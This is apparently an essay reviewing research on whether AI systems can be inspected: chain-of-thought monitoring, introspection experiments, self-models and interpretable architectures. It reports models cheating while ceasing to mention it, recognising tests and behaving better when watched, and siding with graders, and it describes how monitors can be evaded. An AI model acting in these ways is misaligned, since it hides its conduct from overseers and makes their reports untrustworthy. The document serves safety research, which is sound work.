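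The inner search discussed so far is in the network's weights, but a plan can also introduce one. Suppose a planner can choose only sequences of ten moves, each of them left, right or wait. It has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible plans, and none of them can search for anything. If its plans can also include writing programs or giving instructions to other AI systems, one of the highest-scoring plans may be "run a program that keeps looking for faster routes". That plan is a single readable line, but once it runs, the program makes the choices by whatever standard its code contains, so a verifier would have to check the program too.

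Language agents are useful in large part because they can delegate work to other programs and agents, but delegation also makes their plans harder to inspect. A supervisor can read the instruction and perhaps the program. If the program is another trained network, the supervisor again faces planning that may not be readable.

The Sokoban results show that training can produce a learned optimiser, but not that the optimiser will have a bad aim. As far as anyone has reported, the Sokoban agent uses its planning to solve the puzzle, which is what its training rewarded. The o3 experiments suggest that a model's aim can drift from what its developers intended, but they measured only the model's behaviour, not whether it runs a search internally. Evidence of a learned optimiser and a drifted aim in the same system would be much more worrying than evidence of either alone.

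### Testing whether the text carries the plan

One way to test whether an agent follows its written plan is to change the plan. If the agent's notes say "take aisle 4" and an inspector replaces this with "take aisle 7", the agent should take aisle 7. If it still goes down aisle 4, it was getting its plan from something other than the notes.

Inspectors can also test a model without letting it write out its reasoning. Suppose a model schedules 40 deliveries without a collision in 80% of attempts when it can write out its reasoning, but in only 5% when it has to answer at once. Plans of that difficulty almost certainly have to pass through the text. If it succeeded 75% of the time without writing, inspectors could learn little about its plans from an innocent-looking chain of thought. The findings of Pachocki and colleagues suggest that models will come to do more and more tasks nearly as well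 without written reasoning.

Text that a model needs may still not help the people reading it. Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors (2026) list three possible reasons in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. The text may leave out the relevant information, it may include it in a form that nobody can easily understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text. They consider missing information especially serious because a better monitor can't recover it.

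*Monitoring monitorability*, by researchers at OpenAI, scores monitors by multiplying two rates:

> score = share of bad cases caught × share of harmless cases passed

A monitor's score can be calculated by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it passes. If a monitor that reads the chain of thought catches 90% of bad cases and passes 90% of harmless ones, it scores 0.81. If a monitor that sees only the actions catches 50% and passes 90%, it scores 0.45, and the difference measures how much the text adds. A monitor that flags everything scores 0. Researchers have to know which cases are bad to calculate the score, so they can do this only for behaviour they have staged or already understand. A model that recognises a staged test may also behave differently.

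Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe more demanding stress tests, in which a model could do a task only by writing out its reasoning, and researchers looked for ways to make it succeed without the monitor noticing. The models struggled to do this. This is the best kind of evidence that models work out difficult plans in text, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training a model specifically to hide its reasoning would eventually work.

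Developers could also make the text less reliable by accident. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the model's written thoughts. Signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the text rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the thoughts were hidden from training, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

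In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors rewarded models for writing reasoning that was informative about their output, without using a monitor or telling the models which behaviour was bad. Monitoring improved for all three models whose reasoning the team had deliberately made less informative, and also for models whose reasoning had not been degraded. The paper leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or a model that adapted to evade monitors. Reasoning text could also become more informative about ordinary answers while still omitting a rare but important plan.

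The studies of rhymes and Sokoban suggest that researchers could compare what a model writes with what they find inside it, rather than rely on the text alone. Claude's couplet did not mention the planned rabbit until the end of the line, and the omission did no harm. If researchers found an internal plan to get around a safeguard, confirmed by an intervention that it guided the model's actions, and saw no trace of it in the chain of thought, they would know that reading the text was not enough. Finding no such plan would be much weaker evidence that the text was enough, until researchers could recognise long plans outside board games and puzzles.

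## How accurate and how readable are a system's models of itself?

A supervisor who can't follow a system's internal plans might ask the system what it is doing. The answer is useful only if the system has an accurate model of itself and reports what that model contains.

Capable systems need a self-model even if no one inspects it. A robot that can predict its own movements, for example, can test one in simulation before making it. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared robots that used such a model with robots that learned their behaviour directly. The self-model helped more when the robot's body could move in more independent ways, and the number of these ways explained 90% of the variation in the benefit.

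But no system can hold a complete model of itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such a model would have to be as big as the whole system, so any self-model has to leave something out. The warehouse robot's self-model left out the effect of a heavy load on its brakes. Even with unlimited memory, a system would have difficulty predicting itself, because its predictions can change what it does.

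### An agent that proves it should take less money

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs, A and U. U pays whatever amount A takes. A can read both programs, and it spends some time looking for proofs of sentences of this form:

> (if A takes 5, U pays x) and (if A takes 10, U pays y)

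Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If A finds a proof of a sentence in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Let P be the sentence in which x is 5 and y is 0. A proof of P would make P true, even though P looks false because U would pay 10 if A took the $10. Given enough time, A would find the proof and take the $5. U would then pay 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half would also be true, because A would not have taken the $10, and in logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false.

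It might seem that this leaves open whether a proof exists. Löb's theorem, from 1955, settles the matter. It says that if a logical system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. In symbols, with □ meaning "it is provable that":

> □(□P → P) → □P

Because A knows its own code, it can work through the argument about P and prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P. If A searches long enough, it finds a proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking does not help, since a longer search lets A find the proof.

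Löb's theorem implies that a reasoner can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. This is surprising because it seems that a reliable reasoner should accept that whatever it can prove is true. It is also why an agent has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does.

The obvious repairs only partly work. If the agent looks for short proofs first and takes whichever action they support, it takes the $10 in this simple world, but in a world that is harder to predict, the spurious proof may be the shortest. Designers could instead make the agent slightly unsure of its own choice, for example by having it allow for the chance that a cosmic ray might damage its circuits. But then it may imagine taking the other action only while damaged, which would make almost any action look bad.

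Designers could also make the system try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. This gives it real experience, but a rare action can have different consequences from a habit. An agent applying for a job as a security guard might get away with one random theft, but an interviewer who could read its code would not hire it if stealing were its policy.

Language models don't choose their actions by searching for proofs like these, but a more ordinary system can make a similar mistake. Suppose the warehouse robot overestimates the danger in aisle 4 and so never goes there. It then never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate, and its self-model correctly predicts that it will avoid the aisle. An inspector who compared the robot's predictions about itself with its behaviour would find no error.

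### Planting a thought and asking about it

Language models' statements about themselves are hard to check because the models learned from text in which people describe their thoughts, and they can produce similar descriptions whether or not these are true of them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this by inserting a known concept into a model and asking the model about it.

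Lindsey recorded the internal activity of Claude models in response to requests such as "Tell me about dust", then subtracted the average activity for other words to get a pattern that represented dust. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to name the concept, and it had to report the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output.

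At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's publicly released models never reported one. The injected patterns also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

In one failure, the injected pattern was for "ocean" and the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. That result is probably more relevant to safety, because a supervisor will rarely know what to ask about.

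In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of its usable answers but named the right concept in at most 14%. Three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models could detect something unusual without being able to identify it. Some of the reports may also have come from a general tendency to agree, since in one setting Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time.

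The models may not have been detecting injections specifically. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition that left the model's activity alone but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported an injection in this condition, and they could not distinguish it from a real injection even when "the text was manipulated" was one of the possible answers. Singh and colleagues note that a model could detect injections with a simple rule, reporting one whenever its activity was unusually strong, without monitoring itself in any deeper sense. Such a rule would still be useful as an alarm, but it would not show a supervisor what had gone wrong.

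LawZero researchers avoided the problem of meaning by injecting noise. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models two sentences and disturbed each model's activations on one of them. They used either dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero, or Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every value. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model picked out the disturbed sentence about 80% of the time or more, and most did so every time.

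Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Qwen3-32B at first answered "dropout" nearly every time. When the researchers called the options "masking" and "jitter" instead, it no longer favored one answer and identified noise correctly 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced a similar pattern. A simple probe could presumably separate the two disturbances too, but it is puzzling that the model connected them to words it had learned from text.

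*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) partly explains how a model detects an injected concept. In Gemma3-27B, some features respond to the injection and suppress others that would normally make the model answer "no". Removing a direction in the model's activity associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. So a model's "no" may partly reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself.

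A model can also fail to report a state that researchers can read easily. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour. The researchers could decode the state at the point where the model formed its answer, and could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

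*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models learned to make good decisions long before they could describe them faithfully, and that the ability to describe them then emerged suddenly. Questioning a model early in training could therefore fail to reveal a policy it was already following.

Even an accurate self-report may add nothing to what an outsider could find out. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a process should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same resources or fewer. By this standard, the evidence is mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies. But *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study of grammar in which a model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better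 than they matched those of other models.

### Where a model keeps its character

A self-model can also include a character. Developers train language models to act as a helpful assistant, but the models can play many other parts. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) searched the activity of three open models for the difference between the assistant and these other characters. They asked each model to answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They then subtracted the average activity for the roles from the activity for the model's normal character. This gave them a direction in the model's activity, which they called the Assistant Axis.

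Moving a model's activity along this direction changed how it described itself. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to play an economist and then asked where it came from. It normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but when they pushed its activity away from the assistant, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Pushing the models' activity towards the assistant made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a villain.

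Models also drifted along the axis without anyone pushing them. They stayed close to the assistant in conversations about code, and moved away when users were distressed or pressed them about their own nature. Lu and colleagues limited the drift with a rule they call activation capping:

> h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity in one layer, v is the axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the rule moves a model at 3 up by 2 and leaves a model at 7 unchanged. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

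This is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but little evidence about whether a model's beliefs about itself are true. A model could be firmly in character as the assistant and still misjudge its abilities. Distance from the assistant is also a crude measure of danger. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far away, but only the demon is especially likely to give harmful answers.

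### Training a network to predict itself

Developers could also make self-modelling part of training. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify images or film reviews and to predict some of their own internal activity at the same time:

> total loss = w₁ × classification loss + w₂ × average squared error in predicting its own activity

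They then removed the outputs that made these predictions and measured the complexity of the remaining networks. On all three tasks, the networks were simpler than ones without the extra training. More of their weights were close to zero, and they effectively used fewer parameters. A larger w₂ generally made them simpler still. Accuracy in recognising handwritten digits hardly changed, except that the smallest networks failed to learn the task properly when w₂ was very large.

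The networks became simpler because a network can reduce its prediction error by becoming easier to predict, as well as by learning to predict itself better. Suppose one unit's activity switches between 10 and −10, and the network always predicts 0. The squared error is 100. If the network shrinks the activity to 1 and −1, the error falls to 1, even though the prediction is still 0. Simpler networks might be easier to inspect, but Premakumar and colleagues did not test whether people could read them more easily.

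A network that can predict only how active one of its parts will be might not know what that part does, and an inspector needs to know both. Later work has tried to teach networks more useful things about themselves. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), a network intervenes on its own internal parts and learns from what happens.

Other researchers train language models to report on themselves. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) disturbed small models' activity at a known sentence and trained the models to identify that sentence. The training improved the self-reports of models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, with almost no loss on standard tests.

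*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies a more ambitious method. Developers make many variants of a model, each with a known change in behaviour, and train one small add-on that makes every variant describe its own change. They then attach the add-on to a new variant, which could reveal a change that nobody had thought to test for. But the add-on has the same weakness as the reporter for the vault, because it learns only from cases where people already know the answer.

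### Knowing that it is a test

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that introspection could let models tell people about their beliefs, goals and uncertainties. Lindsey sees the same benefit but warns that introspection might also help models deceive. Fornasiere and colleagues want to ensure that a model can't tell training from ordinary use, because a model that can tell them apart might behave well only in training. These aims are hard to meet together, since a model that knows more about its own state and situation also has more clues that it is being tested.

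Models already recognise many tests. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested, and that Apollo Research could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low rates of deception. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its recent models could tell training from deployment and were aware of a grader in most long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning.

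Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 80% of tests, testers will see it break the rule in 2% of them. If its successor breaks the rule at the same rates but correctly classifies 95% of tests, they will see violations in only 0.5%. The successor will look four times as safe in testing but behave no better in real use.

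The testers could correct for this if they knew how many tests the model had recognised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's chain of thought discusses how the model will be graded or rewarded. This measure misses tests that the model recognises without writing anything about them. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

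Dropout might reveal to a model that it is being tested, even if the test is perfectly realistic. Some developers use dropout during training and switch it off afterwards, so a model that could detect it would not need any clue in the text. Fornasiere and colleagues did not show that any model uses dropout in this way, and many recent models are trained without it. Developers who use it could remove the clue by changing their training method.

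Most other clues are harder to remove. The warehouse robot needs to know when its load is heavier than any its engineers tested so it can slow down. It must therefore compare its present situation with past tests, and it could use the same comparison to recognize that it is in a test now. Withholding information about past tests would make the robot less cautious in unfamiliar situations.

### What to design and what to watch

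Engineers should probably design the parts of a self-model that they can measure from outside, such as a robot's braking distance under each load or a language model's error rate on each kind of question. They can store these figures outside the network, update them from real measurements and make the planner use them. The system then does not have to discover its own limits by introspection, and an inspector can check every figure.

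A model's character, its picture of its grader and its recognition of tests are better candidates for monitoring. Nobody can specify the correct internal state for any of them, and training a model not to mention tests might only stop it from mentioning them, as happened with cheating in the Gemini 4 Argon experiment. Developers can look for these states with probes and intervene on them to check that they affect behaviour, as Lu and colleagues did.

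Developers can test a model's self-reports by training it to report states they have planted in it, then checking whether it also reports planted states they kept out of training. If it fails, its reports are unreliable. Passing is weaker evidence that they are reliable, because a deceptive model could report every planted state accurately and still omit states the developers didn't plant.

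## What does building for inspectability cost in capability?

Probes and self-reports both leave doubt about what a network has learned, partly because ordinary training does nothing to make it readable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that training only for performance and interpreting the result afterwards may not be the best way to get a model that is both capable and readable. Developers could instead make readability part of the training. The penalty depends on what people want to read. Confining a network's knowledge of biology to known weights slowed its training by about 6%. To trace how a network closes a quotation mark, researchers used a kind of network that needs at least 100 times as much computing as an ordinary one.

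### Networks with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. They began with every weight in use. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

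The networks learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 small tests, each with two possible answers, and looked for the circuit behind each one, the smallest set of parts that can pass the test. To find it, they pruned the network with a search procedure that switches off as many parts as it can while keeping the probability of the right answer at about 86%. It switches a part off by fixing it at its average activity, so that the part no longer carries information about the input. The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

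In one test, the network has to end a piece of quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes (neurons, and channels that carry signals between layers) and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening mark of either kind, and another gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative signal for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there. The network writes a double mark if the copied signal is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

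OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that this circuit still works when researchers remove the rest of the network, and that the network fails the test when they delete only the circuit's few connections.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a simple list with one averages 0.1. But a nested list of 40 tokens averages only 0.05, so it looks less nested than the simple list. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the network would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. I find this more impressive than the small circuits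 themselves, because reading the network let the researchers predict a failure they had not yet seen.

### The price of sparse weights

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary networks of comparable ability, both to train and to run, because chips multiply whole tables of numbers quickly and gain little from scattered zeros. Setting more weights to zero makes a network of a given size easier to read but worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues improved both readability and prediction by making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, but they have not managed to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such networks will probably never approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, and that training a readable frontier model this way is infeasible.

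Building for inspectability also takes people's time. The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. When leogao (2025) announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to the circuitry behind a system's "high-level goals and principles", which would presumably involve far more than two neurons. In the post, leogao hopes for something more modest, a fully readable model at about the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as a way to learn how such models work in general.

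Using sparse networks to inspect ordinary ones, instead of replacing them, may take less compute. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one that was already trained, with translators that convert each network's activity into the other's. When they switched the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated that change, the ordinary network became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment on when to write a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest building a sparse counterpart for one narrow but important subject, such as deception. Customers could keep using the ordinary model, since only inspectors would need to run the less efficient sparse one.

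### Whether a small circuit describes the network

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports a replication on networks trained on short stories. Sparse networks again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a less consistent advantage on the third. But the pruned circuits did not always show what the full network was doing, a weakness of pruning that matters a good deal for safety.

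Drori first gave the pruning procedure a nonsense task, in which the "right" next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's name. No network would have learned this rule from stories, yet by choosing what to remove, the procedure built a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

Another task used sentences with two names, such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her" because it refers to the first person. The sentences used for pruning always paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could produce the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by using the opposite of the second name's gender. When Drori tried sentences with two men or two women, the full network was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits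 were almost always wrong. Those circuits were using the opposite of the second name's gender, which the network could not have been relying on. An inspector who read one of them would have had a clear but mistaken explanation of the network.

The criticism concerns the pruning and doesn't settle whether sparse training is a good idea. Drori also set the removed parts to zero instead of their average, because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. The objection doesn't affect the prediction about long lists, because Gao and colleagues confirmed it on the full network.

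### One weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights without pruning. They set a single weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the network's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for where the weight matters. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from", both Python keywords.

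To test a rule, they put the weight back only where the rule applies and measure how much of the lost performance returns, which they call recovery. They then repeat the measurement with the weight put back only where the rule does not apply, and call this the inverse.

> score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

If the first step restores 90% of the loss and the second restores 20%, the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75 and its rule applies to no more than half the text. A random rule that applied to half the text would score about 0.5.

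An earlier version of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reported that 17–35% of weights were interpretable in two sparse networks and 5–9% in two ordinary ones. Those figures match a test on one fresh sample of text. The latest version adds a stricter test, which uses ten more samples and counts a weight as interpretable only if its average score is reliably high. Under this test, the shares fall to 15.0% and 9.6% for the sparse networks and 1.5% and 0.4% for the ordinary ones. The abstract gives 12–31% for sparse networks, which matches none of the pairs of rates in the main results. One of the sparse networks has the same architecture as one of the ordinary networks. It had about twice as many interpretable weights as its counterpart on the single sample and about six times as many under the stricter test.

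So sparse networks do have an advantage, but at least 85% of their working weights still have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the great majority of parameters are interpretable if the zeros are counted, but an inspector learns little from a list of connections that do nothing. The rules also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most are simple lists of tokens, and the researchers' format cannot express an idea such as "this refers to a person", so some of the unexplained weights may have a simple meaning that the method could not write down.

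### Concepts that people name in advance

In a concept bottleneck, developers start by choosing concepts that people understand, then make the network compute its answer from them. The warehouse robot's network might have to turn each camera image into scores for "person", "pallet" and "wet floor", then set its speed from those scores. This robot could not represent a worker only as a "five-second obstacle", because its developers would have supplied the concept of a person. But a short list of concepts leaves out most of what a language model needs, so later designs add a channel for concepts that nobody has named.

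The largest test of the idea comes from Guide Labs, a company whose business is models of this kind. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, sets out its aim of engineering models to be understandable from the start. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), published in June, summarises a technical report by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026). The company first labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, from broad ones like sport to narrow ones like ranked-choice ballot counting. Then it trained language models with an extra module just before the output. The module rebuilds the network's internal state as a sum, so the score for each possible next token is also a sum:

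> score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

Suppose the word "stop" has a score of 3.0, of which 1.8 comes from "person", 0.4 from "wet floor" and 0.6 from unlabelled concepts, with 0.2 left over. Switching off "person" lowers the score to exactly 1.2. Few methods for examining finished models can predict the effect of a change so precisely.

Madsen and colleagues measured the loss in capability by training two types of language model with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. The models with the module predicted text slightly worse, but the gap stayed about the same as compute increased. The module makes up only 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B, the company's 8-billion-parameter model, and its share would shrink in a larger one.

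They also report that larger models are easier to understand, by four measures. Larger models recognise the labelled concepts more accurately, keep labelled and unlabelled concepts more separate, pass a greater share of each prediction through concepts instead of the remainder, and represent concepts in a way that better matches their names. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models were trained to recognise the labels, and larger models generally do better at what they are trained on. Also, none of the four measures tests whether a person could use the concepts to foresee a dangerous action.

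Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, against about 58 for the six ordinary models in Guide Labs' comparison, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing. It beat two of the three models that used about twice as much computing, but the third, LLaDA 8B, scored 61.8. Because these models also differ in their data and training methods, the comparison with and without the module is better evidence of how much readability reduces capability.

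No independent test of Steerling-8B's explanations appears to have been published. In the forum post *Steerling-8B*, a sceptic objected that training a model's internal activity to match labels might make the model look interpretable while the labelled concepts had no effect on its decisions. This is partly wrong, because the model's scores for the next token are sums over the concepts. But a concept that affects the scores can still have a misleading name. Madsen and colleagues describe "concept leakage", in which a signal called "sports" also carries information about gender. Similarly, a signal called "routine delivery" might also carry the information that no supervisor is watching.

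Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* reports that concepts without a human-given name typically far outnumber those with one. The concepts are also only the last stage of the computation. Nearly all of Steerling-8B's parameters are in the transformer that works out which concepts to activate, and an inspector can follow that part no better than in any other model. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim to have made the whole model understandable.

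### Confining knowledge to known weights

For some purposes an inspector needs to know only where a network keeps something. Training normally lets every example adjust every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed choosing which parts of the network each kind of example may change. In its simplest form:

> change to a weight = mask × usual change

The mask is 1 in the region set aside for that kind of example and 0 elsewhere. The whole network still helps produce the answer, but only that region learns from the example.

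In the first experiment, a small network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into a list of 32 numbers and then redrew them. The researchers used digits 0–4 to train one half of the list and 5–9 to train the other. A second network given only the half for 5–9 could redraw those digits, but it drew nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

In a language model, Cloud and colleagues confined only the word "California" to one internal number. After training, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also closely tied to that number, although nobody had routed them there. They call this effect absorption. Once a region of the model specialises in a subject, it also tends to pick up related material. This makes the method much more practical, because developers could never label everything.

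Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of the method to confine knowledge of biology to chosen weights, which they could then delete, in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed the model's learning of everything else by 6%. The deletion was fairly hard to undo. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million for a model that had learned biology normally and then been made to forget it. Among models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less knowledge leaked out of the chosen weights in the larger ones.

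Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model a separate module for each of several sensitive subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. A company could switch on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. The researchers scored each version by how far through training an ordinary model reached the same performance. On children's stories, the modular model scored 0.94 for general performance, meaning it matched the ordinary model 94% of the way through training. Models trained from scratch without the sensitive topics scored 0.96.

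The modules were most useful when half of the training data had no labels. With the modules removed, the model scored 0.60 on the sensitive subjects, compared with 0.85 for a model trained without the labelled sensitive data, which had still learned from the unlabelled half. A model that scores 0.60 still has substantial ability on these subjects, because much of what helps it predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which it learns from other data.

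The method worked at every model size tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues say that Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied it to production models. They also warn that clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the approach to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. It trains new, removable experts on hazardous text while training the original experts on general text without the new ones, so that the hazardous knowledge the original experts already hold fades.

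### Training for modules without choosing them

Gradient routing requires developers to specify in advance what each part should learn. Other researchers encourage a network to divide into modules, then examine the result. In *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023), neurons have positions in space, and training penalises longer connections more heavily and swaps neurons to shorten them. Groups of neurons that work together end up close to one another, so people can see the groups. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this to agents that learn from rewards, and adds methods for finding the modules and working out what each one does.

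Modularity need not hurt performance. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that when a problem consists of separate parts, training with a certain kind of noise leads networks to develop matching modules. With little training data, these networks also performed much better on unfamiliar inputs than fully connected ones. This is encouraging for a robot whose mapping and braking are separate problems, but many problems may not divide so neatly.

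A network's visible divisions can also mislead inspectors. Roland and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Golechha and others trained networks to form clusters that interact little. The circuits became smaller, but the clusters did not become more specialised in particular tasks. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) found specialised modules whether training used a few modules at a time or all of them, but the modules worked on their own only when training used a few at a time. Modules that were all used together relied on one another, so an inspector who tested one in isolation would have learned little about what it did in the whole network.

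### World models, self-models and planners

The closest thing here to a readable world model is another circuit from Gao and colleagues, which tracks whether a Python variable holds text or a set of items. Where the program defines the variable, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place that shows its type. When the name comes up again, a second head uses it to find that place and copy the type. The network thus represents a fact that the current line does not show, and people can follow most of the steps. But the fact describes only the current state, not what would follow from an action.

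Steerling-8B's concepts have a similar limit. They might show that the model used "people" and "collisions" to write a sentence, but not whether it was predicting a collision or explaining how to prevent one.

None of these studies looked for a self-model. Gradient routing might help isolate one part of it, since developers could label documents about AI tests and graders and confine what a model learns from them to a removable module. However, the later versions of o3 became more inclined to side with their grader during reinforcement learning, which comes after the model has learned from such documents. Roland and colleagues do not know whether reinforcement learning would strengthen or weaken the separation.

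For planners, the best example is an agent that Cloud and colleagues trained to seek two kinds of target, diamonds and ghosts, on a grid. They used gradient routing to put the behaviour for each target in its own module, with labels for as little as 1% of the data. Removing the ghost module steered the agent towards diamonds. This gives people some control over what the agent pursues, but they still cannot read how it chooses a path.

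Researchers have so far understood more of the planner in the Sokoban agent, which wasn't designed to be readable, than in models that were. Training a similar agent with sparse weights would be a good next experiment. Researchers already know what the original agent's plans look like, so they could measure how much smaller the planning circuit became and how many more puzzles the agent failed to solve.

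## Does an inspected system stay the same when it learns or its situation changes?

Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they worked through by hand. If further training changed those circuits, somebody would have to do the work again, and the old diagrams would not show that it was necessary. MIRI's researchers studied an extreme form of this problem, in which an agent rewrites itself and tries to make certain beforehand that the new version will be safe. An inspection's findings can also stop holding when an unchanged system meets a situation that nobody tried.

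### Trusting a successor by proof

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this agent in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build a successor like itself, which is willing to build another, and so on, the way identical tiles cover a floor.

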